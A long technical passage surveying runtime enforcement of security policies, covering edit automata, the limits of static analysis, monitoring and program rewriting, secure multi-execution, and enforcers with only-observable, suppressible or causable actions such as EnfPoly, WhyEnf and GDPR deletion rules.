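The enforceable and monitorable properties are nearly the same if every run ends and the monitor can observe the end. The monitor can then reach a verdict on any property it can compute for finite traces, though perhaps only after the run is over. Edit automata can enforce every such property that the empty trace satisfies.

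### Two resources and the meaning of an unfinished run

The response theorem resembles the earlier result that edit automata can enforce the renewal properties, for which an infinite trace is valid exactly when it has infinitely many valid prefixes. But the two results differ on some policies. Suppose a system uses two resources and must eventually close each one it opens. The natural rule for a finite trace is that both resources must be closed at the end.

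A run can start with `open1 open2` and then repeat `close1 open1 close2 open2` forever. The system closes each resource again and again, so the infinite trace is valid. But from the first action on, at least one resource is always open, so the only valid prefix is the empty one. The policy is therefore not a renewal property.

The policy does meet Falcone and colleagues' criterion for enforceability, because an invalid infinite trace leaves some resource open forever, and no prefix that includes the last opening of that resource is valid. Yet an enforcer that outputs the longest valid prefix would store every action of the valid run above and release none. No other edit automaton can do better under strict equality, because the system might stop at any step and the run's only valid prefix is the empty trace.

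The renewal condition has two halves:

1. An infinite trace with infinitely many valid prefixes is valid.
2. A valid infinite trace has infinitely many valid prefixes.

The criterion of Falcone and colleagues is only the first half. For an automaton with a single pair of sets $R$ and $P$, the second half always holds, because a valid infinite trace keeps returning to marked states and each return completes a valid prefix. The two-resource policy needs one pair for each resource, and a trace has to satisfy both pairs. A valid infinite trace can satisfy each pair infinitely often without ever satisfying both at the same moment.

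The general proof of Falcone and colleagues does not close this gap. It moves the $P$ states into $R$ within each pair, which gives an automaton with several sets $R$, one for each pair, but their definition of a response automaton allows only one.

An automaton can merge the two conditions into one by working in rounds. It records which resources have been in the closed state since the last round ended, and it ends the round once it has recorded both. An infinite trace completes infinitely many rounds exactly when the system eventually closes everything it opens, so the merged automaton accepts the same infinite traces as before. But it also accepts the finite trace `open1 open2 close1`, because resource 2 is still closed after the first action and resource 1 is closed after the third, which completes a round.

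An enforcer built from the merged automaton releases these three actions together. On the endless run above, it keeps completing rounds, so every action eventually takes effect. But the system may stop after `close1` and leave resource 2 open. Whether the policy is enforceable therefore depends on whether it allows a run that stops partway, even though everyone agrees on the infinite runs.

A busy server can have the same problem with policy B. The policy is a renewal property only because, by convention, one `answer` settles all open requests. If each `answer` settles only the oldest request, a server that always receives a new request before it answers the previous one always has a request open. Every request still gets its answer, but an enforcer that waits until no requests are open never releases anything.

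The renewal and response classes are the same for properties that a finite automaton with one acceptance pair can recognise. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker do not limit their enforcer to finitely many states, so their theorem also covers policies that require counting, such as matching sums of money. They require the empty trace to be valid, but Falcone and colleagues do not.

This last difference affects guarantee properties. To enforce "an `answer` comes at some point", the enforcer that Falcone and colleagues describe outputs nothing until the `answer` arrives. If it never arrives, the output is the empty trace, which violates the property. They suggest that an implementation could label this output as incorrect. Under the stricter rule, the only enforceable guarantee property is the trivial one, which every trace satisfies. This is because if the empty trace satisfies a guarantee property,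 so do all its continuations, and every trace is a continuation of the empty trace.

### Checking an automaton

We can test both conditions on the automaton that recognises the property. A state is settled if it and all states reachable from it are valid endings, or if none of them is. The property is monitorable in the classical sense exactly when a settled state is reachable from every state the automaton can enter.

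Whether a property is enforceable depends on the loops in its automaton. A set of states is strongly connected if the automaton can get from any state in the set to any other, and back to the same one, without leaving the set. An infinite run can therefore keep visiting all the states in the set. With one pair of sets $R$ and $P$, the property is enforceable exactly when no reachable strongly connected set outside $R$ contains both a state in $P$ and a state outside $P$. A run that keeps visiting all the states in such a set is invalid, because it neither returns to $R$ nor stays in $P$, yet it has a valid prefix each time it passes through $P$.

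The automaton for policy B has two states: "nothing open", which belongs to $R$, and "request open", which is unmarked. Neither state is settled, because each can reach the other, so the policy is not monitorable. The only loop outside $R$ stays in "request open" and contains no $P$ state, so the policy is enforceable.

The automaton for policy D has two states. It starts in "last action routine", which belongs to $P$, and the other state, "last action something else", is unmarked. The two states form a mixed loop, and again neither is settled. Policy E adds a third state, "deleted", which the automaton can enter from any other state but cannot leave. This state is settled, so policy E is monitorable, but the mixed loop remains.

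A simple way to find mixed loops is to delete all the $R$ states and then check the largest strongly connected sets of what remains, since any mixed loop lies inside one of them. Checking the largest strongly connected sets of the whole automaton can miss a mixed loop, because a set with an $R$ state may contain a smaller mixed loop.

### Unlimited memory and delay

Falcone and colleagues construct an enforcer with finitely many control states and a separate memory for stored actions. An edit automaton has no separate memory, so it needs infinitely many states for many of the same properties. Separating the memory makes the enforcer easier to build, but the memory still has no size limit, because any number of actions may come between a `request` and its `answer`.

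How much an enforcer stores depends on the class of the property. For a safety property it stores nothing, because a finite trace that violates the property can never become valid again, so the verdict "currently false" never occurs. For a guarantee property it stores the trace until the first good prefix, then releases it and switches off. For a response property that is neither safety nor guarantee, it may have to start storing again after every release, with no bound on any of the delays.

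The response theorem also assumes that the enforcer can observe and hold back every action. Under this assumption, policy C (an `answer` within three ticks) is enforceable because it is a safety property, but no enforcer can actually hold back a `tick`.

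## Enforcement by static analysis, execution monitoring and program rewriting

The enforcers described so far have information only about the actions of the current run. Some mechanisms can also read the program before it starts, or change its code. Schneider left open how much power this extra information gives. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider later compared static analysis, execution monitoring and program rewriting, and found that the differences between them depend on what algorithms can compute.

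### Decidable and enumerable sets

The comparison uses three kinds of sets from computability theory. In the examples, the members are programs.

- A set is *decidable* if some algorithm always determines, in finite time, whether a given item belongs to it. One example is the set of programs that halt within 100 steps on every input.
- A set is *recursively enumerable* if some algorithm eventually confirms every member but may run forever on other items. One example is the set of programs that halt on at least one input. The algorithm tries more and more inputs for more and more steps until it finds one on which the program halts.
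- A set is *co-recursively enumerable* if some algorithm eventually confirms every item outside the set. One example is the set of programs that never halt on any input, since the same search eventually exposes every program that does halt.

A set that is both recursively enumerable and co-recursively enumerable is decidable, because one can search for membership and non-membership side by side until one search succeeds.

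### Why a violation must be recognisable

Schneider's three conditions do not limit the mechanism's computing power. Kim, Kannan and colleagues added such a limit in *Computational Analysis of Run-time Monitoring* (2002). They call a safety property monitorable only if its doomed traces, the finite traces that no continuation can make valid, form a recursively enumerable set. Otherwise, no algorithm could confirm every final violation.

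Their example resembles the ban on sending programs that run forever. A trace consists of a program and an input for it, followed by an endless series of closing symbols, and is valid only if the program halts on that input. A violation becomes final at the first closing symbol, but no algorithm can confirm every such violation.

According to Falcone and colleagues, *Foundations for the Run-Time Monitoring of Reactive Systems* (Viswanathan and Kim, 2005) showed that a safety property's violations are recognisable exactly when the property is co-recursively enumerable.

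This condition is enough to detect violations but not to prevent them. Suppose a policy instead forbids sending any program that eventually halts. A monitor can detect every violation by running a copy of each program the system sends, but the copy may halt long after the program was sent. To prevent the violation, an enforcer would need to know before the `send` whether the program halts.

### Programs as machines with three tapes

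Hamlen and colleagues model a program as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on unlimited tapes according to fixed rules. Their version has three tapes:

- The input tape holds user input, the outcomes of random choices and anything else that becomes available only during the run.
- The work tape is the program's private memory.
- The trace tape records the events that an enforcement mechanism can observe.

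The first event on the trace tape is an encoding of the program, so an execution monitor in this model can read the code, which Schneider's could not. It can compute which event would come next for each possible input symbol, but it must make each decision in finite time.

A policy in this model is a set of acceptable programs. This definition also covers information flow. The following policies separate the three methods.

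| Policy | Static analysis | Execution monitoring | Program rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program halts within 100 steps | yes | yes | yes |
| The program never writes to the disk's boot sector | no | yes | yes |
| The program behaves as if a certain secret file did not exist | no | no | yes |
| The program halts on at least one input | no | no | no |

### From static analysis to monitoring

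A static analysis must accept or reject every program in finite time, before the program runs, so it can enforce exactly the decidable policies. For example, a policy that limits execution to 100 steps is decidable because a program can read at most 100 input symbols in that time, and the analysis can simulate the program on every possible input of that length.

Whether a program eventually halts is undecidable, so a static analysis can enforce only a stricter policy, such as halting within 100 steps, which also rejects programs that halt later. Proof-carrying code can help, because the supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy. The analysis then only has to check the proof, which can be decidable even if the policy is undecidable from the code alone.

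A monitor that can read the code can enforce every satisfiable policy that a static analysis can. It runs the analysis when the program loads and stops the program if the analysis rejects it.

Monitors can enforce some policies that static analysis cannot decide, such as a ban on writing to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. Deciding in advance whether a program will ever write there is as hard as deciding whether a program ever halts, because the forbidden write could come right after an arbitrary computation. A monitor avoids this problem by checking only whether the next step is a forbidden write.

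Monitors still cannot enforce policies that are not co-recursively enumerable. If a monitor can test every finite prefix of a run, an algorithm can apply the same test to all finite prefixes of all the program's runs, one after another, and it will eventually find one that fails if the program violates the policy.

Static analysis is sometimes the better choice, even though monitoring is more powerful. Static analysis does not slow the program down, and it finds a fault before the program runs. A monitor may find the same fault halfway through a computation, and someone then has to undo the work already done.

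### Rewriting the program

A program rewriter is an algorithm $R$ that turns any program $M$ into a new program $R(M)$ before the run. It enforces a policy $\mathcal{P}$ if, for every $M$:

$$R(M) \in \mathcal{P} \qquad\text{and}\qquad M \in \mathcal{P} \;\Rightarrow\; M \approx R(M).$$

These conditions are soundness and transparency, applied to whole programs. The relation $\approx$ specifies which programs count as equivalent, such as those that give the same outputs for the same inputs.

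A rewriter can enforce any decidable policy that at least one program satisfies. It returns acceptable programs unchanged and replaces the others with a fixed safe program, such as one that prints an error message and stops.

A rewriter can also insert a monitor's checks into the program, which produces an *inlined reference monitor*. For policy A (no `send` after a `read`), the rewriter adds code that sets a flag at every `read` and tests the flag before every `send`, but adds nothing before `routine` actions. For the boot-sector policy, the new program simulates the original one step ahead for every possible input symbol, and halts if any of these steps would be a forbidden write. A program that satisfies the policy has no such step, so it runs as before.

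Rewriting is more powerful than static analysis only if no algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent. Otherwise an analysis could compute the rewritten program $R(M)$ and check whether it is equivalent to $M$. If it were, $M$ would satisfy the policy because $R(M)$ does. If it were not, $M$ would violate the policy, by transparency. This argument applies to policies that are defined on individual runs and do not distinguish between equivalent runs. In practice, two programs are usually considered equivalent if they behave the same way, which is undecidable.

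Rewriting can enforce some policies that monitoring cannot, such as the secret-file policy. A directory contains a file whose existence must stay secret, and a program satisfies the policy if it behaves exactly as it would without the file. Checking this is as hard as checking whether two programs behave alike on all inputs, so the policy is not co-recursively enumerable and no monitor can enforce it.

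A monitor could run two copies of the program, one with the file and one without, and compare them. But two runs can be equivalent without matching step by step, so the monitor might have to pause the program for an unlimited time while the other copy catches up.

A rewriter only needs to change the operation that lists the directory so that the list omits the file. The program then can't react to the file, and its behaviour stays the same if it would have ignored the file anyway. The rewriter therefore doesn't need to determine whether the original program would have reacted to the file.

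### What rewriting cannot enforce

No rewriter can enforce "the program halts on at least one input" if equivalent programs are those that halt on the same inputs. Hamlen and colleagues prove this by showing that such a rewriter $R$ would decide an undecidable question. Given any program $M$, the proof proceeds as follows:

1. Build a program $M'$ that takes a number $i$ and an input $\sigma$, and runs $M$ on $\sigma$ for $i$ steps. If $M$ halts in that time, $M'$ halts. Otherwise $M'$ loops forever. So $M'$ halts on some input exactly when $M$ does.
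2. Compute $R(M')$. By soundness it halts on some input, so a search eventually finds a pair $(j, \sigma')$ on which it halts.
3. Run $M$ on $\sigma'$ for $j$ steps. If it halts, $M$ satisfies the policy.
4. If it does not halt, $M'$ loops on $(j, \sigma')$ although $R(M')$ halts there. The two are not equivalent, so by transparency $M'$ violates the policy, and therefore $M$ does too.

The enforceable policies also do not match any class of the arithmetic hierarchy, which sorts sets by how many alternations of "for all" and "there exists" their definitions need. Decidable, recursively enumerable and co-recursively enumerable sets are at the bottom.

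To show the mismatch, Hamlen and colleagues use a policy that accepts only programs equivalent to the universal machine, which can simulate every other program. Checking this policy is harder than checking any recursively enumerable or co-recursively enumerable one, but a rewriter can enforce it trivially by discarding whatever program it receives and returning the universal machine. Any class of the hierarchy that contains this policy also contains all recursively enumerable policies, including "the program halts on at least one input", which no rewriter can enforce.

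### When the intervention breaks the policy

Hamlen and colleagues found that rewriting cannot enforce every co-recursively enumerable policy. A rewriter can build a monitor into the program, but real monitors cannot enforce all of these policies either.

One reason is that the monitor's own intervention may violate the policy. In their model, termination is an event on the trace tape, so "no program ever terminates" is a safety policy that forbids a single event. It is also co-recursively enumerable. But a monitor that can intervene only by terminating the program would itself cause that event. The same problem arises with a policy that requires a program to perform a certain action before it terminates.

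Another reason is timing. Suppose a service lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. When the program declares that it has released the resource, the service may lend it to another program. The policy is that no program uses the resource after releasing it, and there are two ways to test a run:

- Reject a `release` if the program could still use the resource later.
- Reject a `use` that comes after a `release`.

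Both tests accept the same programs, since a program fails either test only if one of its runs contains a `use` after a `release`. The first test would stop the false declaration in time, but it requires predicting what the program will do, which is undecidable. The second is easy to compute, but by the time it fails, two programs may already hold the resource. Membership in the co-recursively enumerable class requires only that some suitable test exists, so the second test is enough to put the policy in the class.

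Viswanathan showed that MaC, a monitoring system for Java programs, could enforce every policy in this class. Hamlen and colleagues consider such proofs misleading because MaC can signal some violations only after the harm has occurred.

They therefore define the policies that monitors can really enforce as those that are both co-recursively enumerable and enforceable by rewriting. The rewriter must be sound for the program and its built-in monitor together, so the monitor's interventions cannot break the policy. Requiring both conditions also solves the timing problem if the notion of equivalence suits inlined monitors and the test respects it. Every prefix-closed test for such a policy then has a version that blocks bad events before they occur and never stops a program that satisfies the policy.

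The proof runs two searches in parallel, one for a point at which the rewritten program, given the same input, has produced an equivalent trace, and one for evidence that the original program violates the policy. If the original program satisfies the policy, the first search succeeds because the two programs are equivalent. If it violates the policy, the second search succeeds, unless the first has already found that the current prefix is acceptable.

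### Running one copy per security level

The secret-file policy is a case of noninterference. Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (2010), enforce noninterference for arbitrary programs by running several copies of the program, one for each security level. Three rules govern input and output:

- Only the copy at a channel's own level writes to that channel. The other copies skip the output.
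- A copy receives real input only from channels at its own level or below. For any other channel it receives a fixed default value.
- If several copies need the same input, the copy at the channel's level reads it and the higher copies reuse the value. A user who has to confirm an action therefore sees the question only once.

In one example, a malicious script in a web-based email program reads the text of a message and adds it to the address of an image on an outside server. When the browser fetches the image, the server receives the text. Running one public and one private copy of the script prevents this leak.

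| Step of the script | Public copy | Private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Read the message text | receives a default value | receives the real text |
| Add it to the image address | address contains the default value | address contains the real text |
| Request the image | sends the request | skips the request |

The method is sound because the copy that produces public outputs never receives secrets. The timing of its outputs also reveals nothing about the secrets if it never waits for the private copy. Devriese and Piessens prove this for a scheduler that always gives priority to the lowest security level.

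The method also preserves the behaviour of programs that leak nothing. The private copy receives all the real inputs, so its private outputs are correct. The public copy receives default values in place of secrets, but its outputs are also correct if the program's public outputs do not depend on those secrets. Each channel then carries the same outputs as in an ordinary run, although the relative order of outputs on different channels may change.

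The proof covers only runs that terminate. A program that writes to a private channel and then loops forever leaks nothing, but under the scheduler that favours the lowest level, its private output never appears because the public copy loops forever and the private copy never runs.

Secure multi-execution prevents leaks without detecting them. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) notes that neither static nor dynamic methods can detect violations of noninterference exactly. Instead of detecting violations, techniques that leave secure programs unchanged silently modify insecure ones, and all such techniques known at the time ran multiple copies of the program. As a result, a leaking program can behave strangely. For example, if its private copy tries to read a public input that the public copy never reads, the private copy waits forever.

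The extra time and memory depend on whether the copies run one after the other or in parallel, and more security levels require more copies. Devriese and Piessens tested two levels with Mozilla's JavaScript engine on a dual-core computer. Running one copy after the other usually at least doubled the execution time but needed little extra memory. Running them in parallel added 2 to 25 percent to the execution time on the standard benchmarks and 50 to 100 percent to the memory use. An artificial benchmark with many slow input and output operations ran faster than normal, because the two copies could wait for different channels at the same time.

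In the later paper *Secure Multi-Execution through Static Program Transformation*, Barthe, Crespo and colleagues achieve the same effect by transforming the program before it runs, which makes the method a form of rewriting. In *Secure Multi-Execution*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld extend the method to declassification, the deliberate release of selected secrets.

### Enforcement without reading the code

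In *Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs* (2015), Ngo, Massacci and colleagues study what an enforcer that cannot read a program's code can achieve in general by running copies of the program on other inputs. The enforcer must answer each input before the next one arrives, so it cannot hold actions back as an edit automaton does. They assume that the programs are deterministic and respond to every input in finite time.

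Every policy that such an enforcer can enforce exactly is a *hypersafety* policy, which means that a finite set of finite runs is enough to prove a violation. One run can prove a violation of Policy A, while proving a violation of noninterference takes two runs with the same public inputs but different public outputs.

The proof resembles the one for halting enforcers. If a program violates the policy, the enforcer must change one of its outputs after observing finitely many finite runs. Any other program with those runs gets the same change, so it must also violate the policy, because the enforcer never changes acceptable programs.

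Conversely, such an enforcer exists for every hypersafety policy that at least one program satisfies, provided an algorithm can decide whether a given finite set of runs already rules out compliance. Ngo and colleagues leave open whether any enforceable policy lacks such an algorithm.

The construction must specify which other inputs to try. Under noninterference, infinitely many runs could conflict with the current one, but it is enough to compare it with a single run in which the program receives only the public inputs. If two runs with the same public inputs produce different public outputs, at least one of them also differs from the comparison run in its public outputs.

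The corrections must also be consistent with one another. Suppose a policy requires opposite inputs to give opposite outputs, and a program always outputs 0. On input 0, a naive enforcer also runs the program on input 1, gets the same output, and changes the current output to 1. On input 1, it runs the program on input 0 and makes the same change, so the corrected program always outputs 1 and still violates the policy.

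Ngo and colleagues solve this by putting the input sequences in a fixed order and comparing each run's output with the corrected outputs of earlier runs. If input 0 comes first, its output stays 0, and the enforcer corrects only the output for input 1.

In the general construction, the enforcer compares the current run with the runs on all earlier input sequences in the order, which is far too slow for practical use. Noninterference is practical to enforce because it needs at most one extra run per security level. Ngo and colleagues found no efficient choice of runs for another policy, which forbids a program's runs from together revealing all $k$ shares of a secret.

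For programs that always respond in finite time, they also found no policy that a rewriter can enforce but their enforcer cannot. Reading the code may therefore add little power in this case, but they did not prove that rewriters and their enforcer can enforce exactly the same policies.

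## Enforcement when some actions can be seen but not stopped

The results so far mostly assume that an enforcer can block any action it observes, but an enforcer can't stop time from passing. In Schneider's example of a maximum waiting time for a resource, halting the system enforces a limit counted in execution steps but not one in seconds, because time keeps passing after the halt. Both limits are safety properties, so whether an enforcer can guarantee a policy depends on which actions it controls as well as on the policy's logical form.

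Basin and colleagues extended the theory by dividing the set of actions $\Sigma$ into controllable actions, which an enforcer can prevent by halting the system, and only-observable actions, which take effect whatever the enforcer does. Clock ticks are only-observable, and so are many administrative changes. For example, a file server may be unable to prevent an administrator from giving someone a new role, but it can detect the change and use the role to determine which files that person may open.

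### The definition of enforceability

The definition starts from a *trace universe* $U$, which contains the traces that can occur and all their prefixes. For policies about time, $U$ consists of the infinite traces with infinitely many ticks and their finite prefixes. This excludes runs in which time stops.

The enforcer runs an algorithm on the trace so far with the attempted action added. If the algorithm rejects the result, the enforcer halts the system before the action takes effect. Call a finite trace *cleared* if the algorithm accepts it and all its prefixes. With $O$ as the set of only-observable actions, a property $P$ is enforceable in $U$ if some algorithm meets four conditions:

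1. It reaches a decision on every trace in $U$ that extends a cleared trace by one action.
2. It accepts every such trace whose last action is in $O$.
3. A trace in $U$ satisfies $P$ exactly when all its finite prefixes are cleared.
4. It accepts the empty trace.

The first condition covers only extensions of cleared traces because the enforcer would have halted the system before any other trace could occur. The second condition, which is new, requires a trace that was acceptable before an only-observable action to remain acceptable after it, since the enforcer can't prevent the action. The third combines soundness and transparency.

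### Two policies about time

The first policy forbids any `login` for at least three time units after a `fail`. Basin and colleagues treat `fail` as only-observable, since an enforcer that could prevent failures would do so. They count a login as too early if three or fewer ticks separate it from a failure. If the failure comes just before the first of three ticks, a login just after the third comes only a little over two time units later.

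To enforce this policy, the enforcer counts the ticks since the last failure. The table shows a variant, which Basin and colleagues also allow, where the enforcer refuses an action and lets the system continue.

| Action | Ticks since the failure | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| `fail` | 0 | can't intervene |
| `tick tick` | 2 | can't intervene |
| `login` | 2 | refuses it |
| `tick tick` | 4 | can't intervene |
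| `login` | 4 | lets it pass |

The policy is enforceable because every violation happens at a `login`, which the enforcer controls. Further failures or ticks never make an acceptable trace violate the policy.

Policy C (every `request` gets an `answer` within three ticks) is not enforceable. Suppose that some algorithm met the four conditions:

- The trace `request tick tick tick` satisfies policy C, so by the third condition the algorithm accepts it and all its prefixes.
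- One more `tick` is only-observable, so by the second condition the algorithm also accepts `request tick tick tick tick`.
- By the third condition, this longer trace satisfies policy C. But it violates the policy, because the request is still open at the fourth tick.

Refusing every `request` would prevent the violation, but it would also prevent the acceptable run `request answer`.

The result depends on the universe $U$ as well as on the clock. If an earlier analysis had shown that the system always answers in time, $U$ would contain no violating traces, and an enforcer that never intervenes would enforce policy C.

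### Safety with only-observable actions

Basin and colleagues generalise safety to match the new definition. In an ordinary safety property, every violating trace has a prefix that no continuation can repair. The generalised notion adds that this prefix must not end in an only-observable action:

$$\forall \sigma \in U : \; \sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i : \; \sigma_{\le i} \notin \Sigma^* O \;\land\; \forall \tau \in \Sigma^\infty : \; \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P \cap U .$$

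Here $\Sigma^* O$ is the set of finite traces whose last action is only-observable. Policy C fails this test on `request tick tick tick tick`. The only prefixes that don't end in a tick are the empty trace and `request`, and an `answer` could still follow either in time.

If an algorithm can decide which finite traces belong to $U$, then $P$ is enforceable if and only if three conditions hold:

- $P$ is a safety property in the generalised sense.
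- An algorithm can decide which finite traces are prefixes of some trace in $U$ that satisfies $P$.
- The empty trace satisfies $P$.

Enforceability requires generalised safety. If a trace in $U$ violates $P$, the algorithm must reject one of the trace's finite prefixes. The shortest rejected prefix can't end in an only-observable action, because the algorithm accepts extensions by such actions. No continuation of this prefix can satisfy $P$, since every continuation contains the rejected prefix.

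For the converse, let the algorithm accept exactly the prefixes of traces in $U$ that satisfy $P$. Suppose it accepts $\alpha$, an only-observable action $a$ follows, and $\alpha a$ violates $P$. By generalised safety, some prefix of $\alpha a$ is beyond repair and doesn't end in an only-observable action, so it must be a prefix of $\alpha$. But $\alpha$ has an acceptable continuation, which is a contradiction. Therefore $\alpha a$ satisfies $P$, and the algorithm accepts it.

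If every action is controllable and every trace is possible, these are the conditions that Ligatti and colleagues found for truncation automata.

Events other than the passage of time can also make a policy unenforceable. Another of Basin and colleagues' policies requires a system to respond to a failure by undoing all its earlier steps in reverse order before it does anything else. Suppose the system takes steps 1 and 2, fails, undoes step 2 and then fails again before undoing step 1. The second failure violates the policy. An enforcer that controls failures can halt the system just before the second one, but if failures are only-observable, the policy is not enforceable.

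### Deciding enforceability and building the enforcer

A policy given as a deterministic finite automaton is not enforceable if an only-observable action can lead from an acceptable state to rejection. The automaton for policy C reaches such a state when a request has been open for three ticks.

For finite automata that may have several possible next states, the problem is PSPACE-complete. This means that it can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the automaton and is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial memory. The problem is also PSPACE-complete for policies in linear temporal logic. Adding numerical time limits to the logic makes it EXPSPACE-complete. The memory needed may then grow exponentially with the size of the formula, because a short formula can contain a very large number and the construction translates each time limit into individual ticks.

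The problem becomes undecidable for context-free policies, which pushdown automata recognise. A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with an unlimited stack. The undo policy needs the stack because the system may have to undo any number of steps. The proof doesn't depend on only-observable actions. For any pushdown automaton, we can form a policy that accepts the empty trace, every infinite trace and the finite traces that the automaton accepts. Every finite trace then has an acceptable continuation, so the policy is a safety property only if all finite traces are acceptable. No algorithm can decide whether a pushdown automaton accepts all finite traces.

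When a policy in one of the two temporal logics is enforceable, the same constructions yield an enforcer. It combines the automata for the policy and the universe and tracks all the states they could be in. After each action, it discards the states from which no acceptable continuation exists. If no states remain and the action is controllable, it halts the system. If the policy has time limits, the enforcer first updates the states for the ticks that have passed since the last action. The size of the automaton for such a policy can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so a synthesised enforcer may be too large to use.

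### Holding some actions back while others pass

An edit automaton can enforce more properties than a halting enforcer because it can hold actions back until the whole trace is acceptable. Actions that the enforcer can observe but not stop interfere with this technique because they still occur while it holds the others back.

Suppose that every `send` needs a later `confirm`, and that no `send` may follow a `revoke`, with which a user withdraws permission. The system attempts `send revoke confirm`, which satisfies the policy. If all three actions were controllable, an edit automaton would hold them back and release them in order at the `confirm`. If `revoke` is only-observable, the enforcer has two options when the system attempts the `send`:

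- It can let the `send` pass. But the system may then stop, which leaves a `send` without a `confirm`.
- It can hold the `send` back. The `revoke` then takes effect first, and releasing the `send` afterwards violates the policy.

Therefore, no enforcer can be both sound and transparent for this policy under strict equality, although an edit automaton could enforce the policy if it controlled every action.

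Renard, Rollet and Falcone built a tool called GREP for this setting. It buffers controllable events and lets uncontrollable ones pass immediately. GREP treats enforcement as a game, because releasing a buffered event is safe only if the enforcer can still uphold the property whatever uncontrollable events come next.

### Suppressing some actions and causing others

An enforcer can also have more than two degrees of control over an action. In *Runtime Enforcement with Partial Control*, Khoury and Hallé arrange actions in a lattice by how much control the enforcer has over them. In *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Hublet, Basin and Krstić distinguish suppressible actions, which the enforcer can prevent, from causable actions, which it can perform itself. In principle, an action can be either, both or neither. Their policies can also refer to the data that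 actions carry, such as a door number or a file's owner.

In the main example, an enforcer supervises a set of doors. It can keep a door closed and can close an open one, but it can't hold a door open. Opening is therefore suppressible and closing is causable. A knock is only-observable, so the enforcer can't guarantee the safety property "nobody ever knocks".

One policy forbids a door from opening within five time units of closing and from staying open for five time units.

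| Time | Attempted action | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | door 1 opens | lets it pass |
| 1 | door 2 closes | lets it pass |
| 5 | door 2 opens | keeps door 2 closed and closes door 1 |

One correction can make another necessary. Suppose door 1 must never open, and door 2 must close whenever door 1 doesn't open. If the enforcer keeps door 1 closed, it must also close door 2. The algorithm therefore repeats its check until it finds no more violations. It never reverses an earlier correction as long as no action is both suppressible and causable. With an action of both kinds, an unsatisfiable policy could make the algorithm suppress and cause the same action forever, so the theorems exclude such actions. The tool EnfPoly accepts such an action if it can treat it as only suppressible or only causable throughout the policy.

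No algorithm can decide in general whether a policy of this kind is enforceable, even if its truth at each moment depends only on the past and present. Hublet and colleagues therefore define a restricted form that guarantees enforceability. In this form, every violation must involve a suppressible action that occurs or a causable action that doesn't, so the enforcer can always prevent the violation at the last moment by suppressing or causing an action. They prove that every enforceable policy in this class has an equivalent in the restricted form, but someone may have to find that equivalent by hand, and no algorithm can always determine whether one exists.

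### Acting before the clock ticks

EnfPoly intervenes only when it receives events. In the door example, if no events arrived between time 1 and time 9, door 1 would stay open until time 9. Hublet, Lima and colleagues address this in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* with a tool called WhyEnf, which can also act before each clock tick.

This makes policy C enforceable if the enforcer can cause an `answer`, because it can insert one just before the fourth tick, which it still can't stop. How useful this is depends on the action. An enforcer can delete a record without help from the system, but it may have no way to compute a meaningful reply to a question.

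Their main example is deletion. A rule based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, requires a system to delete a person's data within 30 days of a request. Suppose a request arrives on day 10 and the system does nothing until day 50.

| Day | Days left | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | records the obligation |
| 11 | 29 | waits |
| 39 | 1 | waits |
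| 40 | 0 | deletes the data before the next tick |
| 50 | – | has nothing to correct |

Because the enforcer waits until the last possible day, it doesn't alter a run in which the system deletes the data by itself on day 35.

A rule that a system must eventually delete all the data it collects sets no deadline, so WhyEnf can guarantee it only by imposing one. This enforcement isn't transparent, because it alters acceptable runs in which the system would have deleted the data after that deadline. Hublet and colleagues prove that in this model, where the enforcer can't delay actions, only safety properties can be enforced transparently.

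The enforcer must also be fast enough. If $t$ is the time between two ticks, the guarantee requires

$$t > \delta_S + 2\,\delta_{SE} + \delta_E ,$$

where $\delta_S$ is the longest time the system needs to report its actions and carry out the enforcer's commands, $\delta_{SE}$ is the longest time a message takes between them, and $\delta_E$ is the longest time the enforcer needs to decide. The factor of two covers the report and the reply.

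### Data-protection rules

Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Enforcing the GDPR*, apply the split between suppressible, causable and only-observable actions to web applications.

| Action | Enforcer's power |
|---|---|
| A person gives or withdraws consent | observe |
| A person asks for access, correction or erasure | observe |
| The application collects data or shares it with another organisation | observe |
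| The application uses data for some purpose | suppress |
| The application grants access, corrects data or erases it | cause |
| The application notifies another organisation of an erasure | cause |

The enforcer can't make anyone give consent, but it can block uses that lack both consent and another legal ground. If a person requests erasure and the application fails to act, the enforcer erases the data. A second rule requires that every organisation that received the data be told of the erasure, so the enforcer also notifies them.

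To apply these rules, the enforcer needs a record of whose data each output depends on. The system attaches a unique tag to every input and carries the tags along as the program computes. Hublet and colleagues built a microblog, a conference manager and a health-record manager on this system.

The later work on WhyEnf considers seven GDPR rules, six of which are enforceable. The seventh, a version of data minimisation, requires the application to eventually use any data it collects. It isn't enforceable because the enforcer can't prevent the collection and can only suppress a use of the data, not cause one. If the enforcer could suppress collection, it could guarantee the rule only by blocking all collection.

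### How fast the tools are

Hublet and colleagues first compared EnfPoly with GREP on three timed policies. EnfPoly took 40 to 90 percent less time on two of them, but GREP was up to 20 percent faster on the third when events were frequent. GREP's memory use grew with the length of the run, while EnfPoly's stayed constant. The policies were adapted from GREP's own benchmarks. Some of the originals were unenforceable under EnfPoly's definition, so Hublet and colleagues made them enforceable by accepting some traces that the originals reject.

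WhyEnf was tested on a real log of about 5,600 events over 515 days, replayed at up to about 50 million times the original speed. It kept up on all six enforceable GDPR rules when each day of the log was replayed in about a fifth of a second. At that speed, the log averaged 51 events per second, and the slowest response took 96 milliseconds. For the deletion rule alone, WhyEnf handled about 630 events per second. Only two of the six rules are transparently enforceable without the ability to act before a tick, and EnfPoly was much faster on those two.

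*Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, presents another tool, EnfGuard, whose policies can also contain calculations and statistics. One such policy requires an alert when the servers in a data centre reboot unusually often. Calculations create a new difficulty for an enforcer that can cause actions. If a policy requires every action with number $n$ to be accompanied by another with number $n+1$, a single action forces the enforcer to cause infinitely many more. EnfGuard therefore accepts only policies in which the actions it causes can lead to only finitely many new values.

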